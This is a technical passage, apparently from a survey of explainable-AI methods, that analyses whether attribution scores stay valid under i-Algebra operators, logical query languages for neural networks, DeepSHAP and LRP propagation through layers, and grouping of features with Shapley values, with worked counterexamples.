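Projection onto separate features can produce scores that don't sum to the change in output. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the full map is $(½, ½)$. If an analyst drills into either feature alone, the other stays at 0, so the product stays at 0 and the score is 0. The two windows are disjoint and together cover the whole input, but their scores total 0 when the output changed by 1, because the interaction effect appears in neither window. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the same point, each window gives a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output again changed by only 1.

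These windows pass the database tests of disjointness and coverage, but their scores do not add up to the original total because each window's scores are computed on a different altered input. Cropping the identity map would keep the original scores, ½ and ½, which do add up to that total. But a cropped map does not show what would matter if the rest of the image were missing, which is what a projection operator is for.

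**Selection.** The new output layer is a linear probe, so the map explains what a probe can read from layer $l$, which may differ from what the rest of the network does with that layer's output. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always both 0 or both 1 in the training data, and the label equals their shared value. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but its first layer passes on both. A new output layer could learn $½x_1 + ½x_2$, which is equally accurate on the training data. At $(1,1)$ the model's own map is $(1, 0)$, while the map for layer 1 is $(½, ½)$.

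Zhang and colleagues selected three successive stages of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and observed that the model's attention gradually focused on the main object. Each stage had its own retrained output layer, so the maps could differ between stages because the network's representation changed or because the new layers learned to use it differently.

**Join** preserves a weighted form of attribution completeness, because weighting the two completeness equations and adding them gives the total in the table. It does not preserve the operator's intended meaning. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the input $(1,0)$ has the map $(1,0)$ and the input $(0,1)$ has the map $(0,1)$. The inputs share no important feature, yet with equal weights their join is $(½, ½)$, which marks both features as shared. Two inputs that each had the map $(½, ½)$ would give the same join.

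Taking the smaller of the two scores for each feature would correctly give $(0,0)$ in the first case, but the scores would no longer add up to the weighted change in output. An analyst therefore has to choose between scores that add up to that change and scores that show the overlap. The paper also describes join inconsistently. It defines the operator as finding shared features, but says that a join of two selections highlights the "most discriminative" ones.

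**Anti-join.** If both maps explain the same output value, the second is the first with its signs reversed. Each step from $y$ towards $x$ reverses a step from $x$ towards $y$, and the Shapley formula gives both steps the same weight. For the function $x_1 x_2$ with $x = (1,1)$ and $y = (0,0)$, the maps are $(½, ½)$ and $(-½, -½)$. The second map adds information only if it explains a different output, such as the score of the other class.

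Zhang and colleagues also use anti-join to compare two models, $f$ and $g$, on one input. They replace the difference inside the Shapley formula with $f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - g(x_S)$ and incorrectly describe the result as the difference between a feature's contributions to the two models. If the models are identical, every feature should score zero, but the formula returns the ordinary attribution map. Subtracting one model's map from the other's would give zero in this case, and in general the scores would add up to the difference between the changes in the two models' outputs.

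### What the user studies measured

Zhang and colleagues tested i-Algebra in three tasks with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 50 workers and 1,250 assignments.

In the first study, workers saw small photographs that two classifiers had labeled differently and had to decide which label was right. Each classifier was correct on 25 of the 50 photographs. Some workers saw a separate map for each classifier, and others saw i-Algebra's two-model anti-join. Accuracy was about 30 percent higher with i-Algebra. The paper's introduction also reports that workers took 29 percent less time, but its results section reports no significant change in time.

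The second task was to spot images that an attacker had altered to fool ResNet50. The attack also made each altered image's attribution map look like that of the original, so a single map was little help. Workers using i-Algebra could inspect several layers and windows of each image. Their accuracy was about 26 percent higher, but the average time per image rose from 60 to 304 seconds. The study does not separate the effect of the operators from that of spending about five times as long on each image.

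The third task concerned poisoned training images, which an attacker had planted to give the model a hidden flaw. An automatic detector had flagged 702 images, only 48 of them correctly, and had missed 399 of the 447 poisoned ones. Workers used the selection operator to correct its mistakes and reached an accuracy of 0.586, with no comparison group. Of the images they called poisoned, 60.9 percent were, and they found 63.4 percent of all the poisoned ones. Given these three figures, about 54 percent of the images must have been poisoned, so calling every image poisoned would have given an accuracy of about 0.54.

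The first two studies suggest that more views of a model can help people make decisions. None of the studies tests whether a guarantee survives a chain. In the first task, accuracy improved with an operator whose published formula does not compute the difference it is supposed to show, so a gain in accuracy does not establish that a guarantee holds.

### Searching stored activations

Database researchers have also built systems that treat a network's activations as tables. *DeepBase* (2018) lets users state a hypothesis about a network's hidden units in a few lines of code, then searches for units whose activity is statistically related to it. It ran such analyses up to 72 times faster than earlier designs. Like a probe's accuracy, this relationship describes the activations but does not show what the model uses them for.

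*DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) finds either the inputs that most strongly activate a chosen group of neurons or the inputs whose activations are most similar to those of a given input. Conceptually, the data form a table with columns for the input, the neuron and the activation. Storing that table for ResNet50 on 10,000 images would take 1.35 terabytes, and recomputing the needed part took about two minutes per query. DeepEverest stores only a coarse index and runs the network on the images that could still be among the answers. This made queries up to 63 times faster while using less than 20 percent of the full storage.

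He and colleagues prove that the search returns the correct top results, provided the distance measure never decreases when one of the differences it combines increases. An image from one search can be the starting point of the next, so similarity searches are easy to chain. Even if each search is correct, the final image may not resemble the first. If three images have activations of 0, 3 and 5 on one neuron, the first image's nearest neighbour is the second, and the second's is the third. The third is 5 away from the first, although neither step was longer than 3.

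### Logical languages for explanations

Another line of research treats the model as data and writes queries as logical formulas. Each formula has one exact meaning, as each operation in relational algebra does. Arenas and colleagues introduced an early example, first-order interpretability logic (FOIL), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021). FOIL applies to models that answer yes or no, and its formulas range over partial instances, which are inputs with some features left blank. It adds only two relations to ordinary first-order logic: $\text{Pos}(y)$, which means the model answers yes on $y$, and $e \subseteq y$, which means $y$ agrees with $e$ wherever $e$ is filled in (*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, 2023).

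That is enough to define a sufficient reason, a partial instance $e$ that fixes the answer however the blanks are filled:

$$\forall y\,\bigl((\text{Full}(y) \wedge e \subseteq y) \rightarrow \text{Pos}(y)\bigr),$$

where $\text{Full}(y)$ means that $y$ has no blanks. The definition also shows which later steps are safe. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and one applicant has both. The high income is a sufficient reason, and so is the guarantor. Combining them gives another sufficient reason, because adding facts to one can't spoil it. Keeping only what they have in common leaves nothing, and an empty application is not a sufficient reason for approval.

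FOIL is deliberately minimal, and papers proposing successors argue that it is too weak for practical use. *ExplAIner* (2026), which introduces a newer query language for classifiers, notes that FOIL cannot express some important kinds of explanation even for decision trees. Amir, Bassan and Katz (*Hard to Explain*, 2024) moved to a stronger logic because first-order formulas cannot encode the size of an explanation, which is needed to ask for a sufficient reason with at most five features. They also show that a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason for a decision tree from which no feature can be dropped, but that the problem can become NP-hard if a second model has to exclude unrealistic inputs. NP-hardness means that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

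### Querying a neural network

FOIL's features are yes-or-no values. In *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to feedforward networks with real-valued inputs and weights. Each neuron in these networks takes a weighted sum of earlier neurons' outputs and adds a constant called a bias. Every neuron except the output neuron then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero.

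Their black-box language can refer only to the function $F$ that the network computes. Its formulas can quantify over all real numbers. For example,

$$\forall b'\;|F(a,b,c) - F(a,b',c)| < \epsilon$$

states that changing the second feature, by any amount, moves the output by less than $\epsilon$. Other formulas can define robustness, or the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would get it approved.

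The white-box language, FO(SUM), can refer to the network's neurons, connections, weights and biases. It has arithmetic and sums, much like SQL, but can only quantify over the neurons, of which there are finitely many. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the output on the value $v$ is

$$b(\text{out}) + \sum_{u:\,E(\text{in},u)} w(u,\text{out}) \cdot \text{ReLU}\bigl(w(\text{in},u)\cdot v + b(u)\bigr),$$

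where $b$ stands for biases, $w$ for weights, and $E(\text{in},u)$ means that the input connects to neuron $u$. Adding the condition $u \ne z$ to the sum removes neuron $z$. Grohe and colleagues call a neuron useless on an input if removing it changes the output by less than $\epsilon$. In interpretability terms, the query performs a zero ablation.

Grohe and colleagues summarize the main theorem as "SQL can verify neural networks." For any fixed number of inputs and layers, the white-box language FO(SUM) can express every linear black-box query, meaning one that never multiplies two variables together. This holds even though the black-box language quantifies over infinitely many numbers.

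A small example, not from the paper, shows why this is possible. Take the network $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and ask whether its output ever exceeds 1. The graph of $F$ is made of straight pieces and can bend only where a hidden neuron switches on. The weights and biases put those points at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The output is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. It is flat to the left of 0 and falls to the right of 1, so a short calculation over two neurons shows that the output never exceeds 1 on any of infinitely many inputs.

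With more inputs, the proof converts the network into a list of linear pieces, uses the boundaries between them to divide the input space into cells, and then answers the query cell by cell. A separate theorem, which has no counterpart in i-Algebra, guarantees that chaining these steps is safe. If FO(SUM) can define the conversion from one structure to another, then any FO(SUM) query on the new structure can be rewritten as a query on the old one with the same answer.

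The theorem also handles double counting. Several neurons can bend the graph at the same point, so a sum over neurons may include the same piece more than once. The rewritten query divides each term by its number of duplicates. This matters for integrals, which FO(SUM) can compute for networks of fixed depth. The black-box language cannot express whether the integral of a function from 0 to 1 is zero.

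Most of i-Algebra would fit into these languages, though neither paper makes the connection. For a fixed number of features, a Shapley value with a baseline is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, so even the linear black-box language can express it. That language can also express projection, join and anti-join. Selection does not fit, because it requires training a new output layer on data that the network does not contain. An exact definition of join would make it easy to prove that join does not find shared features. The query would still be impractical for images, because the Shapley sum has a term for every subset of the features.

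### Depth, cost and the choice of query

Without a fixed limit on the number of layers, FO(SUM) can't express any query that depends only on the network's function, except queries with the same answer for every network. For example, it can't express whether $F(0) = 0$. Grohe (2026) explains the intuition in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*. A formula can only describe local parts of a network, but a long chain of extra neurons can stretch any connection without changing the function.

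In *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) solved part of this problem with recursion, which lets a query process any number of layers in turn. A program in their language is a sequence of stages, each of which adds relations or numerical functions to the network's description and passes the enlarged description to the next stage. The language is therefore closed, unlike i-Algebra.

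Calculations can become unmanageable even in a closed query algebra. One short recursive query squares a number at each step along a path. Starting from 2, it reaches about 4.3 billion after five steps and a number with 309 digits after ten. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a restricted version that forbids multiplying two recursively computed values, and prove that its queries run in polynomial time. Some simple questions remain hard. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input and one output ever produces a nonzero value, because the input's binary digits can encode the true and false values of a logic puzzle.

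The theory does not yet cover transformers, which Grohe and colleagues list as future work. An implementation in SQL, SQL4NN, appeared in 2025.

Getting a correct answer in these languages also depends on choosing the right query. Suppose ten neurons each add $0.9\epsilon$ to the output. Each passes the test for a useless neuron, and another query can correctly count ten of them, but deleting all ten changes the output by $9\epsilon$. FO(SUM) can also test the joint deletion, but this requires a different query, whose answer does not follow from the ten separate ones.

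## Can an attribution be passed back through a chain of layers or models?

A neural network is a chain in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Separate models can also form a chain, as when a bank's loan model uses a credit score from another company's model. Many attribution methods work backwards through such a chain. They divide the final output among the inputs of the last step, then divide each input's share among the inputs of the step that produced it, and so on back to the original features.

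Passing an attribution back through a chain of layers or models preserves completeness under mild conditions, but may not preserve other guarantees. Even if every step computes Shapley values exactly, the final scores can differ from the true Shapley values for the whole chain. In some methods, the scores depend very little on the later layers.

### Gradients and finite differences

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes with an input. If a credit score rises by 2 points for each unit of income, and a loan model's output rises by 3 for each point of credit score, the output rises by 6 for each unit of income. The chain rule of calculus extends this to any number of intermediate values $s_m$ between a feature $x_i$ and an output $y$:

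$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_m \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_m}\cdot\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_i}.$$

The result is the gradient of the whole function, whatever the intermediate steps are. Two networks that return the same output for every input therefore receive the same gradient scores, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

A gradient alone makes a poor attribution because it describes the function only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The output changes by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the gradient at 2 is 0. DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores back layer by layer, uses finite differences instead. It divides the total change in output by the total change in input, which here gives a rate of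 ½. Multiplying that rate by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that finite differences do not obey the chain rule in general. They made the same objection to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related method. The inequality they print doesn't show the failure, because in a chain of single numbers the intermediate difference cancels. The trouble starts when several inputs feed one intermediate value and the method applies the same average rate to all of them. Their appendix has an example with two networks:

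$$f = \max\bigl(\max(x_1,0) - 1 - \max(x_2,0),\ 0\bigr),$$

$$g = \max\bigl(\max(x_1-1,0) - \max(x_2,0),\ 0\bigr).$$

The networks compute the same function. If $x_1$ is at least 1, subtracting 1 before or after the inner maximum gives the same result, and if $x_1$ is below 1, both networks return 0. Both return 1 at the input $(3,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$.

DeepLIFT's basic rule, the rescale rule, gives the two features different scores in $f$ and $g$. In $f$, the value entering the outer maximum rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, a rate of ½. The features contribute 3 and −1 to that value, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the value rises from 0 to 1, a rate of 1, and the contributions are 2 and −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

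How much this matters depends on the purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can arrive at either version by accident, and they see no reason for the scores to differ. Lelièvre and Chen (2024) required implementation invariance in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* because they wanted to compare attributions between models. These scores belong to the input features, which have the same effect on the output in $f$ and $g$. The difference between the two networks may still matter to an analyst who studies their internal parts.

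### The rescale rule

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, extended the rescale rule from the layers of one network to chains of different models. Their method generalizes DeepSHAP, an earlier method that combines DeepLIFT and Shapley values.

Let the chain consist of models $h_1, \dots, h_k$, and let $f_i$ be the result after the first $i$ of them. The method first explains the last model by itself, which gives the scores $\psi^k$. It then works backwards:

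$$\psi^i_j = \sum_m \frac{\phi_{jm}(h_i)}{f_{i,m}(x) - f_{i,m}(x')}\;\psi^{i+1}_m.$$

Here $\phi_{jm}(h_i)$ is the score of input $j$ for the $m$-th output of model $h_i$. The fraction is that input's share of the change in the output, and $\psi^{i+1}_m$ is the credit that the output received from the later models. The formula divides each output's credit among the inputs in proportion to their shares. If an output has the same value for the input and the baseline, the formula sets its term to zero.

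Attribution completeness survives because the shares add up to 1. If the scores for $h_i$ satisfy it, then summing $\phi_{jm}(h_i)$ over $j$ gives exactly the denominator, and

$$\sum_j \psi^i_j = \sum_m \psi^{i+1}_m = \dots = f_k(x) - f_k(x').$$

Each step can use a different attribution method as long as that method's scores are complete. Chen and colleagues use one method for decision trees and another for neural networks. Their proof also needs the unstated condition that an output that did not change received no credit, because the zero in the formula would erase any credit it had. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet this condition.

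Propagated attributions can sum to the correct total even when the individual values are wrong. Suppose a credit score is $x_1 - x_2$ and the bank's output is that score. For an applicant at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the Shapley values are 1 and −1, but the rule returns 0 and 0 because the applicant's credit score equals the baseline's. The preprint of *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proves that the rule is exact when every model is linear, but the proof cancels the difference in the denominator, which is zero here, so it does not cover this case.

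### Exact steps, inexact chain

DeepSHAP is meant to approximate the Shapley values of the whole chain. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general.

A small example, not from their paper, shows the failure. Let $h = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $g = \max(h-1, 0)$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The first step raises $h$ from 0 to 3, and the exact Shapley values are 1 and 2. The second step raises $g$ from 0 to 2, and all the credit belongs to $h$, its only input. The rescale rule gives $x_1$ a third of that credit and $x_2$ two thirds, so the scores are ⅔ and 4/3. The Shapley values of the combined function are different:

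| Order of arrival | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | 3/2 |

Both answers add up to 2. The first unit of $h$ adds nothing to $g$, which stays at 0 until $h$ passes 1. On its own, $x_1$ supplies only that unit, which lowers its Shapley value. The rescale rule assigns ⅔ to every unit of $h$, regardless of the threshold. Its answer is still a recognised attribution, since integrated gradients also gives ⅔ and 4/3 here. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019), an earlier workshop paper by the method's inventors, describes passing nonlinear credit back linearly as "clearly an approximation".

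The approximation can give credit to a feature that has no effect. Suppose that one model returns two scores, $s_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $s_2 = x_2$, and a second model returns $\max(s_1 - s_2, 0)$. The combined output is $\max(x_1, 0)$, which does not depend on $x_2$. At $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the exact Shapley values of the second model are 1.5 for $s_1$ and −0.5 for $s_2$. Splitting the credit for $s_1$ equally between the two features and assigning all the credit for $s_2$ to $x_2$ gives final scores of 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, instead of 1 and 0. The chain therefore breaks the Shapley guarantee that a feature with no effect scores zero, even though each step satisfies it.

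DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which groups the contributions to a neuron into positive and negative and computes a Shapley value for each group. This fixes the example with the networks $f$ and $g$, giving 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. But it doesn't change the scores of ⅔ and 4/3, because both contributions to $h$ are positive and so belong to one group.

Computing the exact values for the whole chain avoids these errors, but Ancona and colleagues consider it feasible only below about 20 to 25 features. Their approximation runs forwards through the layers, tracking the mean and variance of each layer's activations for random subsets of each size. This gives later layers some information about how their inputs vary, which a single pair of input and baseline values cannot provide.

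### Models with separate owners

Unlike exact methods, the rescale rule can be used without anyone having access to the whole chain. A bank can explain its loan model in terms of its own data and the scores it buys from other companies. It then sends the credit for each score to the company that produced it, which passes the credit back through its own model and returns the result. Neither the bank nor the other companies have to reveal their models. Chen and colleagues require only that the companies cooperate and use the same baselines.

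They tested the idea on home equity loan applications, using 22 features to predict repayment. A "fraud" model used 3 of the features, a "credit" model used 9, and a "bank" model used both models' scores and the other 10 features. All the models were simulations, and the fraud model was trained to predict repayment, not fraud. Given random pairs of one good and one bad risk, the bank model ranked the good risk higher about 68 percent of the time. When explained on its own, the bank model relied heavily on the two scores. After the attributions were passed back to the original features, the explanation showed that the fraud score relied on the age of the applicant's oldest account and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

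Chen and colleagues checked the scores by ablation for 1,000 applicants, with 100 baselines each. They replaced the five features that had the most positive scores, or the five that had the most negative, and measured how the model's output changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, two sampling methods that need access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It clearly outperformed LIME and was about ten times faster.

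In a second test, an image network fed a set of decision trees, and the chain recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8 percent accuracy. Chen and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pixels with the highest or lowest scores and found that DeepSHAP outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME and matched IME. DeepSHAP was again about ten times faster than the alternatives.

These tests depend more on the order of the scores than on their size. In the example with $h$ and $g$, the rescale rule and the Shapley values both rank $x_2$ first, so ablating features in that order gives the same result for both. The tests are good evidence that DeepSHAP finds influential features, but they cannot confirm that a feature accounts for a particular share of a decision. Chen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for debugging and finding leads to investigate. They prefer exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes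 decisions, but note that neither is feasible for many credit pipelines.

Gradients would allow an exact version of the same exchange, at least for integrated gradients. The credit company would send its score at each of, say, 50 points between the baseline and the applicant, and the bank would return the slope of its output at each score. The credit company would multiply each slope by its own gradients at that point and average the results. By the chain rule, this gives the integrated gradients of the whole chain, up to the error from using 50 points. This method would not work for the simulated bank, because the output of its decision trees changes only in jumps and has a slope of zero everywhere else.

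### Why later layers can stop mattering

LRP starts by giving the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the output. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains, every neuron then passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If neuron $j$ receives $a_i w_{ij}$ from input $i$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, a property called conservation. When the output at the baseline is 0, conservation is equivalent to attribution completeness, except that biases absorb part of the total.

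*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that in common image networks, LRP's basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. This form of LRP therefore does satisfy implementation invariance. It gives the inputs 3 and −1 in both $f$ and $g$, and biases absorb the remaining −1.

The result can be noisy, and many methods use a variant that keeps only positive contributions:

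$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+}\,R_j, \qquad [u]^+ = \max(u, 0).$$

This variant, the $z^+$ rule, also conserves the total. In each layer, it multiplies the relevance scores by a non-negative matrix whose columns each add up to 1. Passing relevance through many layers multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The relevance map therefore keeps the same pattern whichever output the analyst wants to explain, and only its overall size changes.

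A hypothetical network with two neurons per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every neuron passes 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other neuron in that lower layer. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance $(1, 0)$, and an explanation of "dog" starts with $(0, 1)$. After one layer they are $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three layers they are $(0.504, 0.496)$ and $(0.496, 0.504)$, and after five layers they agree to three decimal places. The total relevance stays at 1 throughout, but each step averages the previous scores, and repeated averaging removes the differences between them.

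The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many layers. It requires that the sequence of matrices converge and that no column of the limit matrix be zero or orthogonal to another. Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effect directly. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when their directions are identical.

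On two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the tested methods reached a convergence score of at least 0.99. The exceptions were basic LRP, DeepLIFT, and one unusual setting of LRP that converged less on VGG-16. Even in a six-layer network, the median score for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999. The rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

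DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. They also examined earlier fixes. One subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class, which makes the result more sensitive to the class but does not prevent the convergence. Another uses basic LRP in the last layers and a converging rule in the earlier ones. In VGG-16, the last layers could then strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but not change the details within them.

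A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), responds by arguing that the maps represent the input information the network uses in its decision, not a score for each input. Such a map may still help a user spot a network that relies on an image's background. But if the numbers are not scores, then their adding up to the output is no longer evidence of how much each pixel contributed.

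### Rules for transformers

Transformers cause a more basic problem, because the original rules do not conserve relevance in them. Layer normalization rescales each vector using that vector's mean and variance. Attention multiplies weights, which determine how much each position contributes, by values, which carry the information, and both depend on the input. The original rules divide a sum among its terms, so they do not determine how to divide this product.

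One solution is to treat the attention weights as constants and pass all the relevance to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes this method, called CP-LRP, and an alternative called AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the weights. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product evenly between its factors. If a weight and a value are both 1, CP-LRP gives them scores of 0 and 1, while AttnLRP gives each ½. Both methods conserve the total relevance, but CP-LRP gives a word no credit for directing the model's attention elsewhere.

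The even split can violate implementation invariance. Suppose three factors $q$, $k$ and $v$ all equal 1 (this calculation is not from the paper). Splitting the credit for $(q \cdot k) \cdot v$ evenly at each multiplication gives $v$ half and the others a quarter each, while splitting it for $q \cdot (k \cdot v)$ gives $q$ half. The Shapley values are ⅓ each with either grouping. The grouping matters in practice because linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention and omits the usual normalization of weights, multiplies three such factors, and programmers choose the grouping for speed.

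Other gaps came from parts of the model that the rules left out. Early implementations for transformers skipped the MLP blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation fails in models that add position information to their input if the attribution ignores the relevance of the words' positions. It adds rules for positions and proves that they conserve relevance in models that handle position inside attention. These details also affect the search for circuits, since *RelP* (2025) uses propagation rules to find circuits in language models.

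The most general repair so far comes from Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*. They studied vision transformers, many of which merge neighbouring parts of an image as they go, and reduced their attention and merging steps to four types of operation:

- linear maps
- products of two quantities that both depend on the input
- normalizations and gates
- rearrangements of the data

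Each of the four types of operation has one rule that conserves relevance, and the rules provably still conserve it when combined. To cover a new model, an analyst only has to label each of its parts with one of these types. State-space models, which process a sequence step by step, include a different kind of operation. Such an operation needs its own rule, but the existing rules stay valid.

Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures. When they extended earlier transformer rules to five models that merge image parts, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the correct total. The faulty maps still did well on a common test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. This is possible because a map whose scores add up to zero still has a highest-scoring pixel. On some datasets, even a fixed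 blob in the middle of the image does very well on this test, because the objects are large and centred.

HiLRP kept the total under control in all these models, a property the location test does not measure. But HiLRP uses the $z^+$ rule where the network merges image parts, and that rule also conserved the total in the networks where Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog. Detecting that failure requires a separate test, such as randomizing the later layers and checking whether the map changes.

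## Can attributions be totalled over features, inputs and models?

Researchers usually combine attribution scores before publishing them. They add the scores of single pixels or genes into larger groups, average them over hundreds of prompts, and sometimes average again over several trained models. In database terms, the scores form a table with three dimensions (feature, input and model) and one measure, the score. Each total collapses a dimension, so it has to meet the three conditions for summarizability: the groups must not overlap, they must leave nothing out, and the aggregation function must suit both the measure and the dimension.

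Signed sums and averages preserve attribution completeness if any feature groups are disjoint and together cover every feature. On one input, the group totals then still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Averaging each feature's scores over many inputs gives numbers that add up to the average change in output. Shapley values and integrated gradients are also linear in the model, so averaging their scores over several models, with the same input and baseline, gives the exact scores of an ensemble that averages the models' outputs.

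### Overlapping groups and leftover features

Biologists often sort genes into gene sets, lists of genes that take part in the same process. A gene may belong to several sets, which violates disjointness, or to none, which violates coverage. To handle this, Chen and colleagues added a rule to DeepSHAP, their method for passing scores back through a chain of models. The rule adds up the scores in each set and puts the remaining genes into a residual group. It then multiplies every group's total by the same factor, so that the totals again add up to the change in output.

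Suppose four genes score 2, 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 7. One set contains the first two genes, another contains the second and third, and the fourth gene belongs to no set. The sets total 5 and 4 and the residual group totals 1. That makes 10, because the second gene counts twice. Multiplying by 7/10 gives 3.5, 2.8 and 0.7, which add up to 7. (The published formula has this ratio upside down. Multiplying by 10/7 would raise the total to 14.3.)

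This restores the total but spreads the correction over every group. The fourth gene loses 30 percent of its score even though it is not involved in the overlap. The rule can also fail when scores have mixed signs. If three genes score 3, −2 and 1, and the second belongs to both sets, the sets total 1 and −1. These sum to 0, which no factor can scale to the correct total of 2. Dividing each gene's score equally among its sets before adding, which the paper does not try, would avoid both problems. It gives 3.5, 2.5 and 1 in the first example, and 2 and 0 in the second.

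Chen and colleagues applied their rule to networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity. Several high-scoring gene sets matched earlier research, including the set for purine metabolism, which is known to change early in Alzheimer's disease. The match makes the explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence that the scores are the right size, because multiplying them all by the same positive number would have left the sets in the same order.

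### Groups as single players

An analyst can score a group of features by adding up their Shapley values, or by merging the features into one player, so that they always enter together, and recomputing the Shapley values. The two methods can give different scores.

Merging features can change their total Shapley value. For example, let $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with input $(1,1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0,0)$. If we switch the features from baseline to input one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the last switch, so the last feature gets all the credit. Each feature is last in a third of the orders and scores ⅓, so features 1 and 2 total ⅔. If we merge those two and switch them together, the pair is last in half of the orders and scores ½.

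Merging two features changes the attributions because the pair then arrives together, which rules out the orders where feature 3 arrives between them. In those orders, one of the pair arrives last and receives the credit.

The separate scores do not determine the merged score. At the same input, the function $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$ also gives each feature ⅓, but its merged pair scores ⅔. An analyst with only the feature scores cannot tell which merged score is right. Similarly, the median of a group cannot be computed from the medians of its subgroups.

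Researchers disagree about which value to use for a group. *The Shapley group value* (2014) proposed treating one group as a unit while the other players remain separate. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat every group as a unit. They prove that each group's score equals the sum of its features' separate scores under two conditions: the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they fill in missing features based on the known ones. If missing features are set to a fixed baseline instead, the first condition is enough, but the product above violates it.

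Jullum and colleagues recommend the merged scores, arguing that only these are proper Shapley values for the groups. They also take much less computation, since sorting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of about 35 trillion.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, reach the opposite conclusion. They study payments for training data, where each player is a data point and each group is a seller. With merged scores, a seller can gain by splitting into several companies. They call this a shell company attack. In the product example, if one seller owns items 1 and 2 and a rival owns item 3, each seller receives ½. If the first seller registers its items under two companies, each of the three companies receives ⅓, so the first seller collects ⅔ for the same data.

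Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a seller's expected total whenever the third difference of average performance, as a function of the amount of data, is positive. This happens, for example, when the returns from extra data diminish, but more and more slowly. To block the attack, they require that a group's value not depend on how anyone divides the other players. They call this faithfulness, but it is unrelated to agreement between an explanation and a model. The only rule that satisfies it and four more familiar requirements is to add up the members' separate Shapley values.

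*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that the merged score is the only rule with the four usual properties once the grouping is fixed. This does not conflict with Lee and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, because only theirs requires consistency between different groupings. An analyst who wants to break a group's score down by member needs that consistency and should add up separate scores. Merging makes sense when the parts never occur alone, as with the pieces of a single word.

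When separate scores are estimates, their errors can accumulate in the total. Under Lee and colleagues' bound, the overall error in the separate values must be ten times smaller than the error allowed in a total over 100 data points. They therefore developed an algorithm that estimates a group's total directly.

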